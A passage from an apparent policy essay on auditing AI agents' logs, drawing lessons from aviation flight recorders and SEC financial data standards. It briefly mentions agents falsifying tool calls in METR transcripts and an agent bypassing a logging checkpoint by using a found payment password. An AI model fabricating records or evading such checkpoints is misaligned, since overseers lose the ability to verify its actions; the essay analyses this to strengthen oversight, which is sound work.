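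The last row of the table shows the most serious problem. Suppose the agent pays a fourth refund, of €3,000, and the software never records it. The next entry will link to `c2f4` as usual, because each entry links to the last recorded entry, even if an unrecorded action came in between. Numbering the entries doesn't help, because the software would give the missing refund's number to the next action it records. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not a goal of their recorder.

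*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that a hash chain kept by an agent's own software flagged none of 28 deliberately introduced omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

A record can also be incomplete because the software stopped reading too early. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) describes a company that hashed the contents of 3,413 public web addresses. For 74 of them, the tool stopped reading at its limit of 8,388,608 bytes. Each of those hashes was correct, and the company could have signed it, but it covered only the first part of the content. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want every important record to show whether the observation finished, which population it came from, and what it excluded.

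### What makes a claim checkable

Zhao approaches the problem from the claim that an auditor has to check. "A person approves every external email" is too vague, because it names no policy, period or records. Zhao calls a claim auditable only if it specifies four things before anyone reaches a verdict:

- the policy, and which version of it
- the actions and the period covered
- the records needed, which the auditor must be able to obtain from named writers
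- the rule for reaching a verdict

For the emailed attachment, policy "P-7, version 3" requires a grant covering each external email with an attachment. A grant is a permission from the authorization server that names the recipient and the attachment's hash. A signed-in person must approve it before the agent sends the email. The claim is that every such email in March met this policy. The agent, the authorization server and the mail gateway each write one of the three records.

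One violation is enough to contradict this claim, but supporting it requires evidence that the records captured every email and that every email complied. Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

Zhao then takes the firm through five states of evidence:

| State | What the auditor has | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| A | Only the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step | Claim undecidable |
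| B | Three logs that agree about one email | That email complied |
| C | An email to press@example.net, with a confirmation in the agent's chat window but no grant | Claim contradicted |
| D | An email with no grant reference, and an hour missing from the server's log | Undecidable for that email |
| E | A signed, hash-chained agent log with three emails, and a gateway log with four | Undecidable for the fourth email |

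In state B, the server logged a person's approval at 10:02:11 on 4 March, and the gateway logged the delivery four seconds later. The recipient and the attachment's hash matched in all three logs. The auditor would have to repeat this check for all the remaining emails in March before finding the claim supported.

A single email is enough for state C. Somebody with the user's account apparently clicked to confirm the email, but the agent's own interface recorded that click, and P-7 requires a grant from the server. The finding doesn't rule out that the user meant to send the email. It also assumes that the server's log is complete, since a gap at the wrong time would turn state C into state D.

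That dependence means a dishonest firm could benefit from losing a log, unless the regulator penalizes the loss. If the firm lost the server's log for the hour of the email to the newspaper, the finding would improve from "contradicted" to "undecidable". Zhao recommends reporting a lost log as a separate failure of record-keeping, but leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when a record doesn't settle a question.

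### Two histories with the same records

State E illustrates a more general result, which Zhao proves with a short lemma. Suppose that in one possible history of March, the agent sent two emails, both with valid grants. In another, it also sent a third email, which had no grant and is missing from its log. The agent's log is identical in both histories.

An auditor who reads only this log must reach the same verdict in both histories. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so the only sound verdict is "undecidable".

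The first concerns coverage. If a violation could always have happened without changing any independent record the auditor reads, the auditor can never soundly find the claim supported. Any history in which the firm complied would leave the same evidence as one with an extra, unrecorded violation.

The second applies the same reasoning to approval. If the policy requires a person to approve the details of each action, the independent records must show that a person approved those details. Otherwise the records can't rule out that nobody did. An independent log that records only "email approved" would therefore be inadequate if the policy covers recipients. The minimum audit fields in one draft internet standard have a similar gap, because they include the action requested but not its recipient.

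According to the third corollary, signatures, hash chains and even outside copies of the hashes cannot reveal what the company left out of its own log. The unrecorded email changes none of the signed entries, so every check gives the same result whether or not the email was sent.

A log that the company writes is much better evidence of violations than of compliance, because even a large number of compliant entries can't rule out that a violation went unrecorded.

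### Testing the assumptions

The proofs assume that the company may leave actions out of the log but never invents them. Real agents have invented actions, such as the falsified tool calls in METR's transcripts.

The three corollaries still hold if a company can also invent entries, because even more histories then fit the same log, which makes support even harder. But findings of violation become less secure. In state C, the gateway shows that an email left the firm, but only the agent's own entry shows that the agent sent it. An employee could have sent the email from a shared account and then added a false entry to blame the agent.

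Zhao also assumes that independent writers accurately record what passes through them, and that the audited party cannot alter their records. In the example, the firm's own IT and identity teams supply the two outside logs. These teams are independent of the team that runs the agent, which might satisfy an internal auditor. A regulator investigating the whole firm has less reason to trust the logs, since the same management could order both teams to change them.

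Ghanem and Al-Bander grade evidence from 0 to 3 according to who could have changed it undetected. An agent's own account of its actions gets 0, and logs that its provider controls get 1. Logs whose hashes an outsider has witnessed get 2. Records get 3 if they are made inside protected hardware that can prove which program produced them. A gateway log that the firm could edit undetected would presumably get 1.

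Zhao's standard of proof is also stricter than a normal audit's. The lemma rules out a finding of support if even one unlikely history would make it false, and Zhao deliberately leaves aside sampling and materiality (how large an error has to be to matter). An auditor could read the code that writes the log, send some test emails and see whether they appear. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests other ways to discover that a company has withheld something, including random samples of logs, comparisons of public and private documents, and protected channels for whistleblowers. None of these methods rules out an unrecorded email, but together they could make one unlikely enough for many purposes.

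### Improving the company's own log

A company can make omissions harder by putting a checkpoint between the agent and its tools. The checkpoint records each action before letting it through. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) states the principle that a designated action must not be able to take effect unless the system logs it.

*Auditable Agents* reports on a checkpoint of this kind called Aegis, which allows each tool call, blocks it, or holds it for a person to review. Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call over 1,000 calls. A language model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond, so the delay is a weak reason for not having a checkpoint. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

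Such a checkpoint can also record what happened before an action succeeded. *Auditable Agents* describes an agent whose email fails a policy check. The agent then changes the text, and a person approves the second attempt. A log of only the final email would not show that the first attempt failed.

The main weakness is that an agent may be able to bypass the checkpoint. If the shop's agent can run code and finds a password for the payment service, it could pay a refund without using the tool that the checkpoint guards. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the checkpoint in protected hardware, so that an outsider can verify which program it runs, but they leave this to future work. Even then, someone has to establish that the agent can't act without going through the checkpoint.

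*Auditable Agents* also ranks a log's integrity on four levels: unprotected, append-only, hash-chained and signed. In state E, the log at Zhao's firm would reach the top level even though an email is missing from it. The framework measures coverage separately, so a buyer who sees only the integrity level could easily assume that the log is complete.

Companies could also log more of the decisions that people make. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) built a hash-chained log that includes approvals, exceptions to normal controls, and formal statements about matters such as licensing. Each entry records the person responsible, the reason and the scope. If the furniture shop had used it, an entry for 9 March might show who removed the €500 limit on refunds and why. But the shop would still be writing the log, and Ojewale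 and colleagues describe a verified timeline only as "complete relative to the stored log".

### Who else might have a record

An auditor can get around the problem by finding someone else who recorded the same action. Financial auditors do this routinely. As *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) explains, some of the files for an audit come from the client and others from third parties such as banks and the client's customers. For AI agents, the main candidates are:

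| Source | What it can show | Who controls it | How a regulator could get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail gateway | Sender's account, recipient, time, attachment's hash | The firm's IT team or an outside mail company | From the firm, or from the mail company if the law allows |
| Authorization server | What the agent had permission to do, and who approved it | The firm's identity team or an outside supplier | From the firm or its supplier |
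| Bank or payment company | Amount, time, receiving account, whether the payment went through | The bank | With the customer's consent, or under financial or court powers |
| Model provider | Text sent to the model and its replies, including the tool calls it requested | The provider | From the provider, if it still has a copy |
| Cloud host | Programs started, network connections, changes to settings | The cloud company, though the customer often chooses what to log | From the customer's account, or from the host if the law allows |

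The bank's record is the strongest evidence of the €4,800 refund, because the shop cannot edit it and the bank needs accurate accounts for its own reasons. But the record would probably look the same whether an agent or an employee had started the payment.

The model provider sees more of the agent's behaviour than any other outsider. In one set of runs, Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's stored copies of all 708 calls to the model, and every copy matched their own outside log exactly. Such copies could show that the model asked for a refund of €4,800, but not that the refund tool ran. How long the provider keeps them depends on its policies and contracts. If the provider also runs the agent, as OpenAI did in the Hugging Face attack, the copies are no longer independent.

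Cloud hosts raise a similar problem. Amazon's CloudTrail service supplies hashes that customers can use to check its logs, but Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that this check relies on trusting Amazon. Trusting Amazon is reasonable in a dispute between a shop and its customer, but much less so if Amazon is a party to the dispute.

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes a purpose-built independent record. Each service that an agent calls would sign a receipt, encrypt it for the agent's owner and publish it in a public log. A shop that runs an agent, for example, could not forge a receipt from its payment company. Each receipt takes under half a millisecond of computing time, but services have little incentive to take part, and Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero. The receipts contain hashes of the inputs and outputs instead of the data itself, so a regulator would need the owner's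 key and the original data to interpret them. Like a company's own log, the record can also be incomplete. An agent that calls no participating service produces no receipts, and a log operator could return ten valid receipts when twenty exist.

Companies may not want to share their full logs with one another, so Ojewale and colleagues suggest that each company publish signed references to its log entries, with a few harmless details, or that a neutral party keep a joint ledger. They leave open who should control access to such logs.

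*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) observes that regulators can compel detailed information only if they already know what to request and from whom. They also need a legal power that covers the records, and Article 21 of the AI Act would not cover a bank's.

### How much outside records can replace

These other records are the best reason to doubt that the trace format determines what regulators can find out. For example, a default trace leaves out the amount of the refund, but the bank has it.

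*Auditable Agents* proves that if a policy depends on a field missing from all the relevant records, nobody can decide whether an action complied, however many events the log holds. An auditor can apply this test to all the available records together, not just the company's log. Suppose the shop requires a manager's approval for refunds above €1,000. The default trace cannot show that the rule applied to this refund, but the bank's record does. An authorization server's log could show whether a manager approved it. If the shop has no such server, it may well be impossible to decide whether the refund complied.

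The reply works best for payments, emails and other actions that affect someone outside the company and pass through a point the agent cannot avoid. It is much weaker for an agent that ranks job applicants or searches a customer's file. A bank also has no record of a refund that an agent refused to pay. In these cases the company's own log may be the only detailed evidence, so its format matters a great deal.

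The log's format also affects how useful outside records are. If the shop's staff handle some of its 300 daily refunds, the bank's list does not show which ones came from the agent. An investigator would need an identifier that appears in both the list and the log, such as the refund number, which OpenTelemetry's default settings omit.

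## What did flight recorders show about choosing what to record?

Airlines, like companies that run AI agents, operate the equipment that records their own mistakes. But since the late 1950s, aviation regulators have specified what that equipment must record. For decades, their requirements omitted data that investigators later needed. Two Boeing 737s that crashed in 1991 and 1994 had no record of their rudder movements, and investigators had no probable explanation for either crash until 1999.

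Airliners carry two recorders. The flight data recorder stores measurements, called parameters, such as altitude and airspeed. The cockpit voice recorder stores the pilots' conversation, their radio calls, and other sounds such as alarms.

### From foil strips to flash memory

The earliest recorders on US airliners scratched lines onto a moving strip of metal foil. They typically recorded altitude, airspeed, heading and vertical acceleration against time. Investigators could work out roughly where an aircraft had flown, but not how the pilots had moved the controls.

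Recorder technology improved faster than the list of parameters that aircraft were required to record. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, reported on the second 737 crash in *Uncontrolled Descent and Collision With Terrain, USAir Flight 427* (1999). The aircraft's recorder used flash memory but recorded only 13 parameters. The rules required up to 31 for aircraft built after October 1991, but only 11 for an older aircraft of a design certified before October 1969. The two extra parameters on the USAir aircraft were exhaust temperature and fuel flow, which are useful for checking engines but didn't help in investigating the rudder.

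### Two crashes with several possible explanations

On 3 March 1991, United Airlines flight 585 was about 1,000 feet above the ground on its approach to Colorado Springs when it rolled to the right and dived, killing all 25 people on board. Its recorder stored five parameters. The head of the investigation told reporters that the data looked routine until the last six seconds, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jet’s Flight Appears Normal Until 6 Seconds Before Crash*. After 21 months, the NTSB reported that it "could not identify conclusive evidence" to explain the crash. USAir flight 427 crashed near Pittsburgh on 8 September 1994, killing all 132 people on board.

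The rudder is the hinged surface on the tail that swings an aircraft's nose left or right. When a pilot presses a pedal, a valve directs hydraulic fluid to move the rudder. In the 737, that valve had two slides, one inside the other. The NTSB eventually concluded that the outer slide had most likely jammed and the inner one had travelled too far, which moved the rudder the opposite way from the pilot's command. A pilot who pressed the left pedal to stop a swing to the right would have made the swing worse.

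Two measurements would have helped to distinguish this fault from a pilot's mistake:

| Force on the pedals | Rudder | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Moves left | The pilot commanded it |
| Left | Moves right | The valve reversed the command |
| None | Moves slightly | An automatic system called the yaw damper moved it |

Pedal position would have been less useful than pedal force, because a moving rudder also moves the pedals and can push them back against the pilot's foot.

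Without these measurements, investigators used computer simulations to find combinations of control movements and wind that would reproduce the recorded flight. They found several for United 585. One involved a reversed rudder. Another involved only a turn of the control wheel to the right, with no rudder movement, but the pilots would have had to fly into the ground when simple corrections would have prevented it. A third involved a rotor, a rolling mass of air that can form near mountains. Boeing proposed a rotor spinning at about 103 degrees a second, but the strongest one scientists had documented in the area reached about 3 degrees a second.

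The NTSB judged a rotor very unlikely, partly because the recorder showed none of the changes in airspeed and altitude that the low pressure inside one would normally cause. But the simulations could not establish how hard the captain had pushed the pedal, because forces of 70 and 500 pounds both matched the data very well.

In the narrower dispute over USAir 427, all parties seemed to agree that the rudder had swung fully to the left, according to the airline's submission in AVweb's *USAir 427*, but they disagreed about why. In its submission, Boeing called the recorder's data inadequate to prove definitive events. Investigators analysed the pilots' speech and breathing, flew tests in the wake of another aircraft, and, according to the NTSB, examined hardware from dozens of aircraft. The wreckage could not settle the question, because the rudder's control valve could jam without leaving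 obvious physical evidence.

In June 1996 an Eastwind Airlines 737 swung suddenly to the right, but the pilots kept control. The plane's recorder stored the heading only once a second, and several simulations matched the data reasonably well. The NTSB noted that more frequent readings would probably have ruled some out.

Zhao's lemma about two histories with the same record describes a similar difficulty for agents. The NTSB could still choose between explanations because it had other evidence and needed to find only the most likely cause. In March 1999 it attributed the USAir crash to a reversed rudder. NTSB's *Uncontrolled Descent and Collision With Terrain, United Airlines Flight 585* (2001) gave the same explanation for the earlier crash, ten years after it happened. But the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, had written in May 1998 that neither testing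 nor experience in service indicated that a reversal had ever occurred.

Two other investigations in 1994 made much faster progress. An ATR-72 that crashed near Roselawn, Indiana, had recorded about 115 parameters, and the NTSB issued urgent safety recommendations within days. A Saab 340B that lost power in both engines had recorded 128, which helped investigators quickly rule out a system fault as the initial cause. Both were regional aircraft, smaller than a 737. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the 737's rudder fault was unusually obscure. But with the extra measurements, the 737 investigators would probably have known much sooner whether to concentrate on the pilots or the valve.

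### Eighty-eight parameters, in stages

In February 1995 the NTSB urged the FAA to make airlines add the missing measurements to every 737 by the end of the year. These included sideways acceleration, the pilots' control inputs, and the positions of the main control surfaces. The FAA agreed with the aim but said this "extremely aggressive schedule" would ground many aircraft at very high cost.

The NTSB thought the industry had overestimated the cost. Its staff watched an installation where planners had assumed that mechanics would have to remove the rear toilets to run wires from the tail. Installation experts pointed out that the wires could go through existing openings, which would save 150 hours of labour. The staff believed airlines could add rudder and pedal sensors in four or five overnight visits.

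The FAA issued its final rule in July 1997, with these requirements:

| Aircraft | Minimum parameters | When |
|---|---|---|
| Already in service | 18 | At the first heavy maintenance check after 18 August 1999, and no later than August 2001 |
| Built after 18 August 2000 | 57 | When new |
| Built after 19 August 2002 | 88 | When new |

For aircraft already in service, the FAA based the requirement on what their installed equipment could handle. The NTSB objected that the list should be based on what investigators needed. The rule required older aircraft to record control positions but not the force pilots applied, so investigators might still struggle to identify another reversal.

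Some airlines took all the time they were allowed to upgrade their recorders. A Metrojet 737 had an unexplained upset in February 1999, a month before a heavy maintenance check, but the airline had scheduled the plane's recorder upgrade for the next such check, in March 2001. Southwest, by contrast, began upgrading a year before the final rule and chose to spend $70,000 per aircraft on 148 of its 737s, about $10.4 million in total, for equipment that would let it add more parameters later.

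In 2003 the US Department of Transportation exempted more types of aircraft from the 1997 requirements, partly because of the cost of retrofitting them. FAA's *Revisions to Digital Flight Data Recorder Regulations for Boeing 737 Airplanes* (2008) gave the 737 its own, longer list of measurements to record. It came more than nine years after the NTSB had recommended extra measurements for all 737s in airline service, and it covered only those built after 18 August 2000.

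### Who writes the list, and who writes the format

In aviation, the choice of what to record is separate from how the data is arranged. Regulators list the required parameters and specify a range, accuracy, resolution and sampling rate for each. The Eastwind incident shows why the sampling rate matters. The recorder took a heading reading once a second, which met the rules but left several explanations open.

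Industry bodies write most of the formats. Airlines and their suppliers write the ARINC family of technical standards, two of which, ARINC 717 and ARINC 767, cover flight data. EUROCAE, a European body for aviation equipment standards, publishes ED-112A, which specifies how recorders must perform and what they must survive. Regulators can make these documents binding by citing them. A 2024 US law requires new voice recorders to meet the FAA standard TSO-C123c, which relies on ED-112A.

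An ARINC 717 recording is a stream of 12-bit words, each of which holds a number from 0 to 4,095. The recorder writes a fixed number of words each second, and the position of a word determines which parameter it belongs to. One second of data might look like this, with invented values:

```
word 1       sync pattern     marks the start of the second
word 2       1710
word 3       2600
word 4       3155
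...
word 256     904
```

A recorded value of 2,600 could be a rudder angle, an altitude or an engine temperature. To find out which, an investigator needs the aircraft's data-frame documentation. It might show that word 3 holds the rudder's position, and that the angle in degrees is the recorded number minus 2,048, multiplied by 0.025. If the 2,600 came from word 3, the rudder was at 13.8 degrees. Layouts differ between aircraft, so an investigator who used the wrong document could calculate a plausible but false angle.

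Regulators dealt with this by making airlines keep the documentation. European rules, for example, require operators to keep it up to date and detailed enough to convert the raw data into ordinary units. ARINC 767, the newer format, lets a recorder store a description of its data layout alongside the data. OpenTelemetry's schema URL could serve a similar purpose for an agent's trace.

Even with the right documentation, the data can be misleading if another system changed it before it reached the recorder. Aircraft computers often smooth sensor readings, for example to steady a cockpit display. If a rudder swings 20 degrees and back in a fraction of a second, the smoothed signal may contain only a gentle movement of a few degrees. The FAA's *Filtered Flight Data* (2010) prohibits filtering some sensor signals unless the operator can show that the original values can be accurately reconstructed.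 Software that edits an agent's messages before logging them creates a similar problem, but the FAA's solution would not always work there, because a company that removes a bank account number for privacy does not want anyone to be able to reconstruct it.

### Voice recordings lost after safe landings

A cockpit voice recorder continuously records over its oldest sound. The FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) reports that the first ones, in 1966, kept 30 minutes, and that US rules later required two hours. A serious crash usually cuts the power, which stops the recorder and preserves the sound from before the impact. If the aircraft lands safely, the recorder keeps running until someone switches it off, and can easily erase the evidence.

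In July 2017 an Air Canada aircraft approaching San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway. It descended to 100 feet and flew over two other aircraft before climbing away. By the time the airline's officials learned how serious the event was, the recorder had overwritten its recording of the approach, so investigators had no direct evidence of how the pilots made their decisions. The NTSB listed 14 cases of overwritten recordings between 2003 and 2018, and had counted at least 14 more by January 2024.

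That month, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Flight 1282 landed safely, but nobody stopped the voice recorder in time, and it overwrote the sound of the accident. The loss prompted new FAA guidance on preserving recordings (Godlewski, *FAA Issues New Guidance to Prevent CVR Data Loss*, July 2026).

Europe moved to longer recordings before the United States. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, adopted a 25-hour standard in 2016. Both this standard and the European Union's own requirement apply to aircraft built after 1 January 2021 that weigh more than 27,000 kilograms at take-off, although ICAO's covers only commercial transport. The US position, according to FAA's *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)*, a notice from August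 2026, is:

| Aircraft | When it needs a 25-hour recorder |
|---|---|
| New airliners | If built on or after 16 May 2025 |
| Other new aircraft of 27,000 kg or more, with up to 29 seats | If built on or after 2 February 2027 |
| Lighter new aircraft outside airline service | If built on or after 2 February 2029 |
| Existing airliners | By 16 May 2030 |

The second and third rows apply only to aircraft that already had to carry a voice recorder.

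The FAA estimated that a 25-hour recorder adds at most $5,209 to the cost of a new aircraft, while replacing the recorder in an existing aircraft costs about $25,000. It estimated that 23,273 existing aircraft would need a new recorder, at a total cost of $582 million, and left retrofitting out of its rule. Congress had already required retrofitting for airliners. L3Harris, which makes recorders and so had an interest in a larger market, counted only 8,243 commercial aircraft. At the same price per recorder, the total would be about $206 million.

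### Pilots' objections

Thirty-seven people and organisations raised privacy concerns when the FAA consulted on its proposal. Pilots' unions feared leaks, discipline and prosecution. Others pointed out that a 25-hour recording would include earlier flights that had nothing to do with an accident. Some warned that pilots who expected their employer to listen would talk less openly, which could cause accidents.

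Under Annex 13, ICAO's rules on accident investigation, the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. States may not release cockpit recordings for purposes other than accident investigation unless a competent authority decides that the benefits outweigh the harm to the current and future investigations. The Independent Pilots Association complained that some countries still use recordings in criminal cases.

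The FAA may not use a recording to impose civil penalties or take action against a pilot's licence. A separate US law, printed at the front of the NTSB's report on United 585, keeps the board's accident reports out of civil lawsuits for damages. Pilots have less protection from their employers, because the FAA does not control what an airline does with a recording after the FAA returns it. The FAA still went ahead because it judged that the safety benefits outweighed the privacy concerns about recordings that it holds.

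### What carries over to AI agents

The 737 investigations suggest recording a command and its effect separately. For the furniture shop's refund, this means recording the amount the model requested, the amount the tool received, and the amount that left the bank. If the record contains only the last figure, either the model or the software could have caused an error, just as either the pilots or the valve could have been at fault in the 737 cases.

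Regulators could also copy the FAA's division of labour, in which the agency names the parameters to record and leaves most of the layout to industry. The draft European logging standard instead leaves the provider to decide which events matter. An equivalent of the FAA's approach for agents would be a compulsory minimum record, which several people have proposed, and a duty to keep the documentation needed to read it.

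Such a list would be harder to write for agents. Every airliner has a heading, an airspeed and a rudder, so its designers know in advance what a recorder could measure. An agent might issue a refund, which has an amount and a customer, or run a database command, which has neither. A list for all agents would need more general facts, such as the tool, the agent's version and the person who approved the action. Knowing the right parameters doesn't guarantee that anyone will record them. Cost delayed the rudder measurements on the 737 for years.

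Gaps in an agent's record are also harder to fill than gaps in a flight recorder's. Investigators can use aerodynamics to estimate the rudder's movement from the aircraft's heading, but they can't calculate the size of a refund from how long the tool took to run.

Aviation regulators deal with a small number of large manufacturers and must certify each design before it carries passengers. Thousands of companies can build an AI agent from widely available software, usually without asking a regulator for approval. But agents are much easier to upgrade than aircraft. A company can turn on an opt-in telemetry field without any physical work, so regulators have less reason to allow the long deadlines that airlines received. The continuing expense of storage and the risk to privacy may be bigger obstacles than the upgrade itself.

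The limits on using cockpit recordings don't fully suit AI agents' logs either. They exist partly so that pilots will speak freely and investigators can learn from mistakes, whereas a regulator enforcing the AI Act may want an agent's logs because they could justify a fine. The regulator could still protect individual employees without protecting the company, for example by limiting when an employer can use approval records to discipline them.

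Agents also have no equivalent of the NTSB, which has legal powers to investigate and spent years publicly criticising the FAA over the 737. METR could examine the Hugging Face attack only on terms agreed with OpenAI. An airliner crash is also almost impossible to conceal, but a shop may be the only party that knows its agent refunded the wrong customer.

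## What did financial data formats show about who controls a record?

Unlike aviation regulators, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has had to get standard records from thousands of companies, as a regulator of AI agents would. It requires public companies to label the figures in their accounts so that computers can read them, and it requires exchanges and brokers to report each step in the life of a stock or options order. In both cases, the SEC left private bodies to work out much of the detail.

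### How a figure becomes a tagged fact

A person can usually find a company's revenue by reading its annual report. A program finds this harder, because one company calls the figure "revenue" and another "net sales", and one gives it in thousands and another in millions. XBRL, short for eXtensible Business Reporting Language, attaches a set of labels to each figure. A labelled figure is a fact, and an invented furniture chain might report one like this:

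```
concept    us-gaap:Revenues
entity     0001234567                  the SEC's number for the company
period     2025-01-01 to 2025-12-31
unit       USD
value      48000000
```

The concept comes from a taxonomy, a published dictionary with thousands of entries. Each entry defines a concept and specifies its data type and whether the figure applies to a single date or a period. The taxonomy also links related concepts, so a program can check, for example, that sales minus the cost of sales equals gross profit.

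If the taxonomy has no suitable concept, the company can create one, called an extension. The furniture chain might create `oakco:AssemblyRevenue` to report its income from assembling customers' furniture. Unlike a custom attribute in an OpenTelemetry trace, the new concept comes with a label that the company must file with the accounts, so a reader can see roughly what it means. But a program that compares a hundred furniture chains still won't match `oakco:AssemblyRevenue` with a competitor's `homeco:InstallationIncome`, even though they mean the same thing.

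The SEC's rules allow an extension only if the taxonomy has no appropriate concept. The company decides whether that is so.

### Errors and unnecessary extensions

The SEC's mandate began with about 500 of the largest companies, for quarters ending after 15 June 2009. Other large companies followed in 2010 and the rest in 2011. The SEC did not require auditors to check the tags, and it limited companies' liability for early mistakes made in good faith.

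Debreceny, Farewell and colleagues checked the first round of filings, from about 400 companies, and found that a quarter had errors (*Does It Add Up?*, 2010). Many came from confusion about plus and minus signs. Suppose the furniture chain has sales of $48 million and costs of $30 million. The taxonomy requires costs to be entered as a positive number, which the program subtracts from sales. If the company enters minus $30 million, the program calculates a gross profit of $78 million instead of $18 million, even though the printed accounts are correct.

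In *XBRL Mandate: Thousands of Filing Errors and So What?* (2013), Du, Vasarhelyi and Zheng counted 4,260 errors in 4,532 filings. They also found that companies made fewer errors as they gained experience.

Extensions are harder to judge, because a company can tag a figure accurately and still make it useless for comparison. *Flex or Break?* (Debreceny et al., 2011) examined extensions in filings from April 2009 to June 2010 and found that 40 percent were unnecessary, because the taxonomy already had a concept with the same meaning. Each of these took a figure out of automatic comparisons for no benefit.

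The same result suggests that most extensions had some purpose. Some split an existing concept into parts or combined several, and others described something the taxonomy lacked. An investor might well want to know that a furniture chain earns a third of its income from assembly, but under a strict ban on extensions the chain could have reported that income only as part of total revenue. These figures come from the first year or so of the mandate, and both companies and the taxonomy have changed a lot since.

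SEC staff looked at custom tags again in 2014. Large companies were using them less and less, but smaller companies showed no similar decline, and some of the high rates seemed linked to particular outside firms that prepared the filings. If so, a company's choice of filing firm partly determined how comparable its accounts were.

For years, companies filed one version of their accounts for people and a separate XBRL version for computers, and the figures in the two could differ. In 2018 the SEC adopted Inline XBRL, which puts the XBRL tags inside the document that people read. A company can still choose the wrong tag, but it no longer has to keep two copies of each figure consistent.

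### Who maintains the dictionary

XBRL US, a non-profit, built the first full taxonomy for American accounts under a contract with the SEC. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), the private body that writes American accounting rules, has maintained it since 2010. FASB publishes proposed changes each year, invites comments, and releases a new version. Companies cannot use that version in their filings until the SEC accepts it.

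The SEC also influences FASB by recognising its accounting rules as authoritative and reviewing its budget each year. Most of that budget comes from a compulsory fee on public companies, so FASB doesn't depend on donations from the companies whose accounts its taxonomy describes. If a common extension merits its own concept, FASB can add it to the next version of the taxonomy, and the SEC can tell companies to stop using old versions.

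The Financial Data Transparency Act of 2022 extends common data standards to nine federal bodies, including the SEC, the Treasury and the main banking regulators. They published a joint rule in June 2026. According to XBRL US (2026), the rule adopts the Legal Entity Identifier, an international code, to identify companies. It sets out properties for file formats instead of choosing a product. As far as practicable, the data should be searchable and machine-readable, with a schema and a taxonomy that define what each field means.

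When the rule took effect on 1 October 2026, nearly four years after Congress passed the Act, the agencies had agreed on how to describe their data. But according to FDIC (2026), the rule changes no reporting requirement until an agency takes further action. The accounting firm KPMG expects each agency to do this by issuing its own rules.

### Why the crash of 6 May 2010 took months to reconstruct

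On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell sharply and recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. The Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points at its lowest. A few shares traded for a cent and others for $100,000. The SEC and the regulator of futures markets published their main report on this "flash crash" on 30 September, almost five months later.

The trades were in computers, but no single record covered them all. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes the sources that regulators had to combine:

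| Source | What it contained | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic blue sheets | Completed trades, with customers' details, supplied by brokers on request | No orders, changes or cancellations |
| Order Audit Trail System | Orders and trades in Nasdaq-listed and over-the-counter shares | Did not cover all exchange-listed shares until about 2011 |
| Consolidated Options Audit Trail System | Orders, quotations and trades in options | No shares |
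| Exchanges' own data | Activity on one market | Nothing about what happened elsewhere |

The blue sheets are named after the blue paper forms that brokers once filled in. They contain only completed trades, so they are of little use for detecting spoofing, in which a trader places orders to mislead others and cancels them before they go through.

Analysts also had to convert the sources to a common format and match their entries. Matching works only if the sources share "key fields", such as an order number, and those fields are detailed enough. If two brokers each sent an order for 500 shares of the same company in the same second, and the exchange's record had no field for the broker's order number, an analyst might not be able to tell which entry belonged to which broker. The SEC described the whole process as cumbersome and prone to error.

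### Following an order from birth to execution

The SEC proposed a solution, Rule 613, on 26 May 2010, 20 days after the crash, and adopted it in 2012. The rule required the exchanges and FINRA, the industry body that supervises brokers, to build a Consolidated Audit Trail together. *Government in the Dark*, by the securities industry trade group SIFMA, describes the audit trail as a response to the crash, though a rule this complicated was probably in preparation beforehand.

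The audit trail collects a report whenever someone creates, sends, receives, changes, cancels or executes an order. Suppose an investor asks Broker A to buy 1,000 shares. Broker A passes the order to Broker B, which sends it to an exchange. In simplified form, with invented identifiers, the reports might look like this:

```
reported by   event                        own order ID   shared ID
Broker A      receives customer's order    A-17
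Broker A      sends order to Broker B      A-17           R-1
Broker B      receives order               B-52           R-1
Broker B      sends order to exchange      B-52           R-2
Exchange      receives order               X-90           R-2
Exchange      executes 600 shares          X-90
Exchange      cancels 400 shares           X-90
```

Each firm keeps its own order numbers. The central system follows the chain from `A-17` to `R-1`, `B-52`, `R-2` and `X-90`, then gives all seven events a single identifier. The SEC calls this a "daisy chain approach". In an OpenTelemetry trace, the software instead passes along one identifier from the start. The daisy chain is more practical among competing firms, because each firm needs to agree an identifier only with its immediate neighbour.

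When an order moves between firms, both the sender and the receiver report it. If Broker A reports sending order `R-1` and Broker B reports no such order, the unmatched entry shows that something is missing. Zhao argued that an auditor of an AI agent needs this kind of independent record to check for omissions. Even in finance, the check fails if both firms leave the order out, because there is then no unmatched entry to find.

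The duplication costs money, and the FIA Principal Traders Group, which represents firms that trade with their own money, has asked the SEC to eliminate duplicate reports of orders and cancellations sent to exchanges. In April 2026, the SEC asked whether reports from only one side would be materially less accurate. An exchange's own report would normally be enough to show what the exchange did, but dropping the broker's report would remove one way to check whether the exchange's record was complete.

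The audit trail would also have missed part of the 2010 crash. The official report identified a large automated sale of futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as an important trigger. The Consolidated Audit Trail covers shares and listed options, and a different agency regulates those futures. A regulator can specify its own fields well and still miss the start of an event that begins in a market another agency regulates.

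### Why it took more than a decade

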